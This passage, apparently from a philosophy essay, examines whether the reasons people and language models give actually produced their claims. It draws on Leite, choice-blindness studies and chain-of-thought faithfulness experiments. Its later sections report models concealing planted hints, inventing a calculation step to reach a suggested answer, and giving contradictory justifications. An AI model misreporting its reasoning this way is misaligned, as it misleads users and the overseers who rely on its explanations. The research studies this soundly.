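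Harman's account can't allow criticism of the reasons a person gives for a belief to count against her. On his view, when she says "these are my reasons", she is either offering a hypothesis about what explains her belief or advising herself on what should explain it. If a critic shows that the reasons are bad, she can agree and add that they may not have been the real basis of her belief, which might still be perfectly justified.

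Leite also argues that the Spectatorial Conception can't explain why we may criticise people for their *actual* reasons. If those reasons were just facts to be discovered, someone could find out that her belief rests on a terrible reason and reject that reason at the same time. She would be saying that her belief is based on it but that she doesn't base her belief on it, which Leite considers incoherent. He thinks the problem is that, on the Spectatorial Conception, a person's own evaluation of reasons never directly determines what her beliefs rest on. Such a basis would be no more hers than her heart rate is, and it would be unfair to judge her by it.

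It wouldn't help to add that a person's deliberation reliably *causes* changes in what her beliefs rest on. Leite says that a skilled hypnotist may reliably control what his victims believe, but that this doesn't make their beliefs his.

Leite's point about escaping criticism is the most relevant to assertion. A speaker owes her hearers a justification for what she asserts, and they can only examine the reasons she gives them. If she could disown those reasons whenever they failed, there would be little point in asking for them. The argument from incoherence is less convincing, because people do say things like "I only think so because my father did, and I know that's no reason". Leite accepts that a person can admit that her own reason is bad, but says that this is a failing on her part, whereas on the Spectatorial Conception it would have to be a fault in the processes inside her. A causal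 theorist might reply that it can be both.

### When a stated reason becomes the speaker's own

Leite's own account has two conditions. To believe something on the basis of a reason, a person must

- believe the reason, endorse it as adequate support, and be committed to responding appropriately if it proves inadequate;
- be such that this endorsement and commitment help to explain, in ordinary psychological terms, what she believes, thinks and does.

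Responding appropriately means giving up the belief, or hedging it while looking for better support. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models do anything similar.

On Leite's view, someone who believes something for a good reason must also be able to express that reason, unless something such as exhaustion, anxiety or temporary amnesia prevents it. She doesn't have to be articulate, since a mechanic can show why he blames the fuel pump by tapping something with a screwdriver and saying "Listen to that". But Leite can't make sense of a person who believes something for a good reason and can only ever give bad ones, even when nothing interferes. He says that in such a case the good reason at most affected her.

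A person doesn't need to deliberate or say anything to take on such a commitment. If you remark that someone has recently crossed a snowy meadow, and I see footprints in front of you, I can assume the footprints are your reason. You would cite them if I asked, and you would reconsider your claim if they turned out to be a dog's.

A person who rationalises may sincerely offer reasons, and use them when he thinks the matter over by himself, but they don't explain why he believes what he does, so Leite denies that he has made them his own. Leite says his account can deal with Lehrer's lawyer with slight modifications, which he doesn't spell out. On the conditions as they stand, the lawyer endorses the argument but doesn't believe on the basis of it, because the cards explain his belief. Leite and the causal theorists therefore agree that a reason doesn't count if it makes no difference to what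 the person thinks. They disagree about whether it must have made that difference before she stated it.

Leite argues that a belief can be justified even if it has no particular basis. He believes that he lives in the United States, and he can think of plenty of evidence for it, but he doesn't hold the belief because of any one piece of that evidence. Such a belief is justified if the person could successfully defend it and doesn't already hold it for bad reasons. Defending it establishes the person's right to hold it, and can also establish that they had the right all along. Leite compares defending a belief to achieving checkmate rather than announcing that one has already won.

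If the same holds for assertions, a reason that a speaker first formulates after a challenge can sometimes show that she was entitled to make the claim. Leite limits this to cases where the speaker did not hold the belief on a bad basis and can defend it without acquiring new information or insight. Andrew Wiles, for example, eventually found a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but he did not possess it when he started looking.

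A student who knows that 3,599 is one less than 60² but answers "not prime" without thinking is a borderline case. If she then sees that the number must be 59 × 61, she might be using what she already knew or having a new insight, and Leite doesn't claim that the line is sharp. A student who says "not prime" to every large odd number is easier to judge. She already has a bad basis for her answer, and finding the factors later can't make her original answer justified.

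### Objections to Leite

Leite's position has the awkward consequence that young children's and animals' beliefs aren't justified, because they can't defend them. He replies that these beliefs aren't unjustified either, because this kind of assessment doesn't apply to them. We can rely on a dog's bark as we rely on an instrument, but the dog can't give us its word.

In *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism*, Perrine sets that issue aside and raises two other objections, drawing also on Leite's later papers. One concerns the *persistent interlocutor*, who responds to every reason by asking for another without giving any grounds for doubt. People don't think a speaker has to keep answering such a person. Leite proposes that she needn't defend a claim if she correctly and responsibly believes there is no reason to doubt it.

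Leite illustrates the rule with a woman who tells her spouse that her sister is unhappy with her job. The spouse asks why she thinks so, and she replies that her mother has just told her on the phone. It would be ridiculous for the spouse to then ask why she thinks it was her mother. Perrine points out that the woman may well have had no reason to doubt her first claim either, and that she would have been right and responsible to think she had none. Leite's rule would then make the spouse's first question out of order too, even though it was a normal question to ask.

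Leite says we shouldn't understand the example that way, so Perrine offers another. After painstaking study of his state's tax law, a man correctly concludes that houses built between 1962 and 1975 don't qualify for a certain tax break. He tells a friend who is filling in a tax return. Surely the friend may ask how he knows, even if the friend is confident there is no reason to doubt the claim.

Perrine is right about this case, and the same holds for 3,599: a speaker who has checked the factorisation twice still owes an answer to someone who hasn't and asks "how do you know?" But the objection concerns when a speaker may decline to answer, so it doesn't affect Leite's account of what she does when she answers. Marsili's notion of a redundant challenge handles the example better. The friend's question is appropriate because the two of them haven't yet settled whether the claim is true, even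 if one of them may be certain of it.

Perrine's other objection is that Leite's principles lead to an endless regress. Leite holds that a justified person must be able to give an adequate reason for each of her beliefs, that the reason must itself be justified, and that she may not argue in a circle. Perrine imagines Selina, who has just three beliefs, *p*, *q* and *r*, each a good reason for the other two. To defend *p* she bases it on *q*, and to defend *q* she bases it on *r*. She then needs a reason for *r*, but her only other beliefs, *p* and *q*, already depend on it. So *r* isn't justified, and *q* and *p* lose their support. If she had ten beliefs, the same thing would happen after a few more steps.

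Leite replies that beliefs a person hasn't yet based on anything can be justified because she *could* defend each one, even though she couldn't defend all of them at once. Perrine concedes this, but says that it doesn't help someone who has actually gone through her beliefs in order. Leite also suggests that Selina could defend *r* by saying that there is no reason to doubt it, defend that by saying that there is no reason to doubt *that*, and so on. Perrine argues that this regress is vicious. And Leite can't simply require Selina to stop at *q*. She may be entitled not to look for a further reason, but that doesn't mean she must not look for one.

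Titus and Carter's worry about requiring an extra belief also applies to Leite. According to Perrine, Leite holds that someone who bases a belief on a reason must justifiably believe that the reason supports it. Selina then needs another justified belief at each step in her chain of reasons, and so she faces further regresses at each one.

These objections are serious for Leite's theory that a belief is justified only if the person can justify it. They weaken his narrower claim, that someone who sincerely offers a reason commits herself to it, much less. One can accept that claim and still hold that some beliefs need no defence. In a conversation about 3,599, the reasons soon come down to a multiplication that both people can do, so neither needs a general theory of where reasons end.

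### What an operative ground could be for a model

A language model's answer always has causes. The question is whether any of them is also a reason on which the model based the claim.

One candidate is the training data. If a list of composite numbers in the training text included 3,599, the list may explain why the model later answers "not prime". But the list changed the weights, and the model doesn't consult it when it answers. Leite similarly says that countless experiences and remarks formed his belief that he lives in the United States. They explain why he has the belief, he says, but that sort of explanation doesn't determine the reasons for which he holds it now.

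A more promising candidate for the model's reasons is something active inside the network while it computes the answer. When Claude added 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Only one number of roughly the right size ends in 5, so together these results support the answer 95, and they seem to have produced it. On Harman's view, they look very much like the model's reasons, even though Claude described a different method.

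Leite would disagree. A person who judges where a ball will land relies on elaborate representations of its motion, but Leite thinks it ludicrous to say that she is committed to all of them as her reasons. He adds that processes psychologists would like to model as reasoning can also occur in creatures that can't endorse anything. He would probably say the same about the two paths. He also denies that describing one's own psychology is a way of justifying a belief, because the speaker must put the description forward as a reason on which the belief stands or falls. On this view, even a perfectly faithful account of the network's activity would not be a justification unless the model offered it as such a reason, assuming that a model can.

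Sometimes a model may have no reason on which it bases a claim. If it says "not prime" about nearly every large number, that habit causes its answer about 3,599 but doesn't support the claim about that number in particular. If asked why it thought so, the model would have to say it was guessing to be honest. The model that apparently judged the sentence about the throw-in by the position of the options had no such reason either, since an option's position isn't a reason to think a sentence plausible.

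Philosophers have had a version of this argument about *explainable AI*, a field that develops methods for explaining the outputs of networks too complex to follow. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations in terms of a machine's beliefs and goals. He relies on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli claims only that something in a machine can play the role of beliefs in our predictions, not that machines literally have them.

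Zerilli thinks that such an explanation is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, as long as it reliably predicts what the system does. He imagines a tool that rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending as high if the offence scores above 8 out of 10 and the prisoner is over 21, or if the prisoner has too many earlier offences. This rule lets us predict that an 18-year-old first offender whose offence scores 7 will get a low rating. It doesn't matter to Zerilli whether the rule matches the network's inner workings. We explain people's decisions by their beliefs and aims without scanning their brains, and he sees no reason to demand more of a machine that does a person's job.

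Zerilli says that to know why a decision was made, we need to know that the factors we cite really influenced it. He tests this by asking whether those factors would predict the same outcome again. The explanation that throw-ins are common in football fails this test because the model gave the opposite verdict when the labels were swapped. "It found the factors 59 and 61" would also fail if the model went on to call prime numbers composite. So the test can expose a false reason without showing what happened inside the network. But Zerilli writes about networks that classify cases, and in his examples people devise the explanations. A chatbot writes its own, so its explanation is another output that may not fit its other behaviour.

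Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that Zerilli, and Baum and colleagues, are wrong to think that explainable AI methods reveal a machine's reasons. Graff thinks that neither of the two main families of theories of reason explanation fits these methods. On causal and dispositional theories, a person's reason is a state that moves her to act and that she regards as counting in favour of what she does. Graff finds it unclear how the states of an opaque network could amount to that attitude. On interpretative theories, a reason explanation must correctly say why a decision seemed right to the decision-maker, who must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff concludes that we should describe these methods' explanations as causal, because talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on the system too heavily.

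Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be appropriate to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons, starting from the premise that we use these systems because they work so well for us. Their conclusion fits a functional notion of a reason, on which a system's reason is information that plays the right part in determining its output, even if the system isn't aware of it. Suppose a bank's network lowers an applicant's score because of her late payments. Graff can accept that the late payments caused the lower score and still deny that the network treated them as counting against her.

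Much of this disagreement is about how much the word "reason" implies. Zerilli wants an explanation that lets an outsider judge a decision, and for that it may be enough to know that the late payments lowered the score. Graff wants to know whether there is a decision-maker whose view the explanation conveys. The difference matters in practice when a hearer can't check the reasons and must trust the speaker's judgment. A patient whose doctor calls a mole harmless relies on the doctor having seen certain features *as* signs that it is harmless. If Graff is right, a network that classifies moles offers no such judgment, however accurate it is.

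*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also objects to treating people and machines alike, disputing the claim that their decisions are equally opaque. People who explain a decision often then adjust their conduct to fit the reasons they gave, whereas AI explanation systems don't. This fits Leite's view that giving a reason is a commitment, and it suggests why a human reason can be informative even when it describes the past poorly. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience may be wrong about what swayed her, but she has given others a standard to hold her to when the next inexperienced person applies.

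Conversational models may be different from the systems in that debate, since they can respond when someone challenges their reasons. Marchettoni's *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (2025) uses Brandom's philosophy to argue that the complexity of neural networks doesn't prevent AI systems from being rational agents. He says a system can take part in our exchange of reasons if it can give reasons and ask for them. On the causal view, a model that cites 59 × 61 has given its own reason only if the factors led it to say "not prime". On Leite's view, the factors could become its reason when it cites them, if the model can make commitments and this one affects what it says next. If the user then pointed out an error in the multiplication, the model would have to withdraw the claim, hedge it or find another reason.

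## People who give reasons that did not move them

### Explaining a choice by what seems plausible

People can be wrong about what led them to a claim, too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect. The model that chose option B regardless of the option's content, and justified its choice with remarks about throw-ins, made the same kind of mistake.

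In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. That pair was chosen to suggest "Tide". On average, pairs chosen this way doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. When the experimenters asked the students to explain their answers, those who had named Tide said that it is the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could remember nearly all of the pairs.

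Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this position judge which causes would plausibly produce a choice like theirs and report those, rather than consulting a memory of how they chose. This is something like the fresh-text view applied to people.

The best evidence for their explanation is that outsiders give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a job application and rate the applicant. The experimenters varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women then said how each detail had influenced their ratings, while outsiders, who hadn't read the application, guessed how such details would influence their own ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports matched the real effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none), but the outsiders did as well, at 0.98.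 For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, the women's correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders did no better.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people's reports to be accurate when the real influence is easy to notice and plausible, or when people follow explicit rules, as when a card player plays a trump because she has no cards in the suit led. They also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that the data don't hold up once one considers how the experiments may have prompted people's answers. They also objected to treating agreement between participants and outsiders as evidence that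 participants lack access to their own thinking.

### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study shows a pattern across a group, so it can't show how much position influenced any particular shopper. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who give reasons that did not move them. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over a photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. On three of those trials, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected.

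Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting every later sign of detection raised the total to no more than 26%. When they didn't notice, people usually explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Independent raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found these as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had, so they can't have been the reasons for the original choice. Others fitted only the face the person had actually chosen, such as praise for a smile when the substituted face wasn't smiling, so people sometimes gave their real reasons even after a swap.

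The researchers call this effect *choice blindness*. Their work on it continues Nisbett and Wilson's line of research, as Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) point out in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*. Later experiments, some by the same group, found the effect for sounds, tastes and smells, and for moral and political opinions. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) applied the method to decisions about investments and pensions. The size of the effect depends on the design. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. People missed the change in nearly 41% of these trials.

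Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that participants fail to notice the swaps. They ran two experiments with 64 people, using photographs on a screen instead of a card trick, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more after a swap whether or not the person reported it, and participants often said afterwards that they had noticed swaps without mentioning them. Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps and keep quiet. Johansson had already told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment confirmed that participants hadn't simply been afraid to say that something was odd.

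A widening pupil shows that something in the person registered the swap, but she may not have known that she had chosen the other picture. The new experiments also gave people five seconds to look at the picture before explaining their choice, so we can't infer from them how many people in 2005 noticed the swap and said nothing. But they weaken the conclusion that participants sincerely believed their explanations. Someone who notices the swap and praises the picture anyway is bluffing, perhaps out of politeness. Whether or not she notices, the reasons she gives did not lead to her choice.

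### Asking for causes and getting justifications

One objection to these experiments is that the participants may have answered a different question from the one the psychologists meant to ask. "Why did you choose that pair?" can mean "What caused you to choose it?", but in a shop it more naturally means "What is good about it?" A shopper who praises the weave is answering the second question. A psychologist who marks her answer wrong because the pair's position caused her choice is treating a justification as a failed report of what caused it.

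The objection is fair for the shoppers' first answers, but they also denied that position had affected their choice when the interviewers asked about it, and that question could only be about causes. Nisbett and Bellows also asked the women explicitly how each detail had influenced them. So the experiments show that people misreport influences on their judgments, but not that every answer to "why?" is meant as a report of such influences.

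*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that researchers have confused a person's decision process with its psychological causes. A shopper might know that she compared the stockings and chose the last pair, but not why that pair seemed better. The stocking study then wouldn't show that she is wrong about her decision process, which is what introspection is supposed to reveal.

Gascón (2020), in *Putting Reasons in their Place*, replies to the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who argued from this kind of research that we are so bad at identifying the sources of our beliefs that theories of knowledge perhaps shouldn't take reasons seriously. Gascón accepts the research but thinks it concerns only *explanatory* reasons, which explain why someone believes or does something. *Justifying* reasons, his name for supporting reasons, needn't have caused the belief or action.

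Gascón gives three arguments for separating reasons from causes. Arthur Eddington's observation in 1919 that the Sun's gravity bends light gave Albert Einstein a good reason to believe the theory of relativity, which he had already come up with. People are also supposed to abandon a reason that turns out to be bad, but nobody can abandon a cause, because it lies in the past. Finally, Gascón thinks he disbelieves in an afterlife partly because he went to university when such ideas were out of fashion. If causes were reasons, his critics could attack his upbringing instead of his arguments.

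The first two arguments work only against the view that reasons are the *original* causes of a belief. Most causal theorists also count the causes that sustain a belief now as reasons, so they can say that Einstein acquired a new reason in 1919 and that someone who drops a bad reason stops relying on it. The third argument is better, because it shows that explaining how someone came to a view often doesn't help us decide whether the view is right.

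Kornblith raises a difficult case for Gascón. Jim, a member of a hiring committee, rejects a woman with strong credentials and cites several weaknesses in her record. His colleagues point out that people tend to rate women lower than men with the same credentials. If reasons have nothing to do with causes, Jim can reply that his reasons are whatever he says they are. Gascón accepts that Jim can say this, but adds that it doesn't make his reasons good ones. If a weakness matters, it must matter in every similar case, so the committee should check whether Jim overlooked the same weakness in men.

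This is a sensible test, and Jim's colleagues can apply it without knowing what moved him. But they only have a reason to run it because they suspect that something other than the weaknesses he cited moved him. Causes are evidence about whether someone's judgment deserves trust, even if they don't justify the conclusion.

### What rationalising may be good for

People's habit of inventing reasons may be useful rather than a malfunction. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) describes rationalization as working out, after acting, which beliefs and desires would have made the action rational, and then often adopting them. He thinks this is useful because much of our behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, and rationalizing it can turn the information they contain into beliefs.

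In Cushman's example, custom in Fiji forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of it is toxic and especially risky for foetuses and infants, but most mothers avoid it because of the custom. A woman might suppose that she avoids the fish because it is dangerous. That wasn't her reason, but the fish is dangerous, and from that she can conclude that she shouldn't feed it to her baby or to sick people. Cushman calls her explanation a "useful fiction".

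Suppose she tells a friend not to eat the fish, and the friend asks how she knows it is bad for her. The answer "It's dangerous" supports the claim, but her only evidence of the danger is the custom. She would do better to say that everyone here avoids the fish in pregnancy. That is a form of deferral, and it lets the friend judge how far to trust the custom. The taboo also covers some related species that are harmless, and the invented reason would be false about those. So a rationalization is at best as reliable as the habit behind it. The shoppers' habit of preferring the last pair had nothing to do with quality, so the reasons they gave were not evidence of quality either.

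According to Cushman, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber claimed in a 2011 article that reasoning evolved mainly for changing other people's minds. According to Gascón, they say in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people use reasons to justify themselves to others and to persuade them, and that most of the reasons we give are after-the-fact rationalizations. On their account, people who reason alone are rehearsing for future discussions, and people also developed the ability to evaluate the reasons others give them.

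This theory depends heavily on that ability. A skill for winning arguments would favour convincing reasons, which aren't necessarily good ones. Giving reasons leads towards the truth only if listeners can tell which reasons are good, and that is hard when they can't check a reason for themselves.

Altay and Mercier (2020), in *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, reply to Cushman that the data don't show that rationalizations improve our reasoning or decisions. They think people rationalize to protect their reputations, and that rationalizations change behavior because other people hold us to them. Both accounts could be partly right, as Cushman says about theories like Mercier and Sperber's. Neither shows that an invented reason is a good one, but both explain why people would keep giving such reasons and listening to them.

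### The parity argument

This evidence suggests a defence of language models, which we can call the *parity argument*:

1. People often give reasons for their claims that did not lead them to make those claims.
2. We still count many of these people as having justified their claims.
3. So the fact that a reason did not lead the speaker to make a claim doesn't by itself prevent it from justifying the claim.
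4. When a model's stated reason is unfaithful, it has the same fault.
5. So this fault can't by itself disqualify the model's reason.

The conclusion is modest. It doesn't say that models' reasons are good, or that faithfulness never matters.

People certainly do sometimes give reasons that did not move them, but the classic experiments are poor evidence of how often. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and people rarely encounter card tricks in ordinary life. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) examined a more common kind of decision. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, that differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the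 weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

The task was easy for participants who had relied on a single feature, about half of the sample in the studies of homes, but the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without them. Morris and colleagues also showed people's choices to observers and paid them to work out the weights accurately, but the observers did worse than the people who had made the choices. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain their own judgments no better than an outsider could. Morris and colleagues think earlier studies underestimated people by assuming that everyone weighs up all the features, when most participants in the new studies used shortcuts.

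These results fit the stocking study. People seem to know which of the features in front of them they cared about, but to miss influences, such as position, that they would never regard as reasons. So "often" in the first premise is too strong for decisions that people make by considering explicit reasons. The argument could still work with "sometimes", because the third step needs only one clear case of a justification that didn't move the speaker.

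The experiments don't show whether we still count these people as having justified their claims, because nobody in them had to decide whether the reasons were good enough. The shoppers' reasons clearly weren't good enough, because the pairs were identical and no remark about the weave could show that one was better. The shoppers therefore failed to justify their claims even on the truth reading.

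Arithmetic is a better case. Most adults answer "56" to 7 × 8 from memory. If a child asks how they know, they may say that seven sevens are 49 and another seven makes 56. They didn't get the answer that way, and everyone may know that, but nobody would say they had failed to justify the answer. The premise is true of reasons like this, which the hearer can check.

But the adult was entitled to say "56" before she thought of the other reason, because she reliably remembered the multiplication table. Jim may have based his verdict only on prejudice, and once his colleagues suspect this, they stop taking his word for it and examine the files themselves. If they find that he was right about the weaknesses, he has given a justification for the conclusion, but we wouldn't say he was entitled to reach it. We forgive a speaker for giving a reason that isn't her real one much more readily when she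 had another good reason.

Whether a model commits the same fault depends on what its stated reason conceals. When Claude said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it was like the adult with 7 × 8, because the paths inside the network also supported 95. If it's unfair to say that the adult failed to justify her answer, it's unfair to say so of Claude. A version of GPT-4 that called nearly every number composite was more like a shopper who always prefers the last pair, except that the factors 59 and 61 would prove its claim that 3,599 is composite. The parity argument therefore supports counting the factors as a justification of what GPT-4 claimed, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was entitled to claim it.

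A critic can also reply that listeners who take a person's stated reasons at face value will usually learn something about how she reached her conclusion, because people's reports are often right when they reason explicitly, as in the studies of homes and films. That makes the reasons useful even when listeners can't check them. Whether listeners may treat a model's reasons the same way depends on how often those reasons are faithful, and the parity argument doesn't help answer that question.

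The other reply is that people are committed afterwards to the reasons they gave. Leite treats this commitment as part of having a reason at all. Gascón thinks that giving a reason publicly commits us to adapting our later behaviour to it, and that when we are undecided, we tend to choose whatever best fits the reasons we already gave.

Experiments on choice blindness suggest that giving a reason doesn't by itself commit people to it very strongly. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people have shown a stronger preference for the substituted option seconds after explaining why they "chose" it. But when Sagana and colleagues told participants that their ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals, participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials. This is limited evidence,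 because recalling a rating isn't the same as acting on a reason. It fits Altay and Mercier's view that other people hold us to the reasons we give. Jim's colleagues can remind him of what he said and think less of him if he ignores it.

A chatbot has no comparable reputation to protect in a conversation, but a user can still hold it to its reasons by pointing out that one of them is false. If it then gives up the claim or looks for better support, its reasons constrain it in one of the ways that matter for people. If it just produces another reason for the same answer, it is doing what we criticise in people who rationalise, and comparing it with people no longer helps its case.

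## Whether reasoning written before an answer shows what produced it

Most of the evidence on how often a model's stated reasons are faithful comes from experiments on chains of thought, which can influence the answer because the model writes them before it.

### Planting a cause

In one method, researchers give a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

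Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used three kinds of hint: an expert's recommendation of an option, a formatting tag marking an option as correct, and a fake earlier reply in which the model seems to have already chosen the option. The fake reply changed the models' answers most often and the tag least often. The software always picked the most probable token, which largely rules out chance as the cause of these changes.

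Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. In their written reasoning, the models justified the option they picked and never mentioned the pattern.

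In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before replying. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the prompt included a hint that gave an explicit answer, such as "the answer is C". The models usually adopted this answer and gave reasons for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports that the same study found acknowledgements in less than 20% of samples, so the exact rate is uncertain, but in both accounts the models usually did not mention the hint.

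A model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning can mislead a user about how much support its answer has. Suppose a user mentions that an expert favours option A, and the model picks A for that reason. If the model said so, the user would know it was deferring to the expert and could decide how far to trust him. If it argues for A from the subject matter instead, its answer looks like a second opinion that agrees with the expert's.

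In another experiment, which Barez and colleagues also describe, Anthropic researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps ending in 4, one of which gave a cosine as 0.8. The researchers traced the computation inside the network and found that the model had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because it leads to 4. The text was worse than incomplete, because it presented a made-up number as the result of a calculation.

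### Changing the written reasoning

Another method is to keep the question the same and change the chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model a problem about an imaginary people, 30% of whom own a television. Of those, 24% own at least four. The model multiplied the percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning and let it continue from there. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer evidently depended on the written reasoning.

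How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied widely between tasks. Lanham and colleagues also cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. In a 175-billion-parameter model, reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested two ways in which written reasoning might help a model without its content mattering. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave the model as much text to process but didn't improve its accuracy, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps. Having another model reword the reasoning hardly changed the accuracy, so the model probably wasn't hiding information in its choice of words.

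On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of the one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer confidently without reasoning, so it relies less on what it writes. Their experiments with addition fit this explanation. Models relied more on their written steps when the sums were harder, and larger models relied on them less than smaller ones did on the same sums.

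### Causal and explanatory faithfulness

The experiments that alter the reasoning test what we can call *causal faithfulness*, which is whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The experiments that plant hints test *explanatory faithfulness*, which is whether the reasoning correctly describes what produced the answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) makes much the same distinction between research that checks whether changing the text changes the answer and research that checks whether the text mentions a planted cue.

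Written reasoning can affect an answer without fully explaining what produced it. For example, a hint may lead a model to write a false step and derive its answer from that step, without the text showing where the step came from. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) allows for this by treating as separate questions whether altering the reasoning alters the answer and whether the reasoning captures all the information in the prompt that bears on the answer.

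Written reasoning can also correctly describe how a model reached its answer without having influenced that answer. A model might recognise 3,599 as one less than 60² before it writes anything, and then write that this is how it knows the number is composite. The description would be correct, although the model would have given the same answer without writing it. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after the answer is settled may still be faithful, though they say it has more ways of being unfaithful.

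Only text that comes before an answer can be causally faithful to it, since later text can't affect what the model has already written. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that tests like Lanham's concern how a model decides given the text, whereas an explanation given on request starts from an answer that is already fixed. Such an explanation can at most be explanatorily faithful to the answer.

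Separating the two properties also helps with an apparent conflict about model size. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, tested 62 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters and found that larger models are *more* faithful. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word. A model could mention every influential word just by repeating the whole question, so they scored how closely a model's mentions of the inserted words matched the words' influence on its answers.

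Siegel and colleagues were therefore measuring explanatory faithfulness, while Lanham and colleagues were mainly measuring causal faithfulness. A larger model may depend less on its written reasoning and still be better at mentioning what affected its answer. But mentioning a word is only a rough sign that the model has explained the word's effect.

### Contradictory justifications without a planted cause

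One objection to these experiments is that ordinary prompts don't contain misleading hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" in separate conversations. The correct answers can't both be yes.

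One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, explaining in one of them that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. One of its arguments was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each argument might seem plausible on its own, but a model that really decided by hemisphere would have answered yes to the second question.

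Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points;
- the question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

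The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
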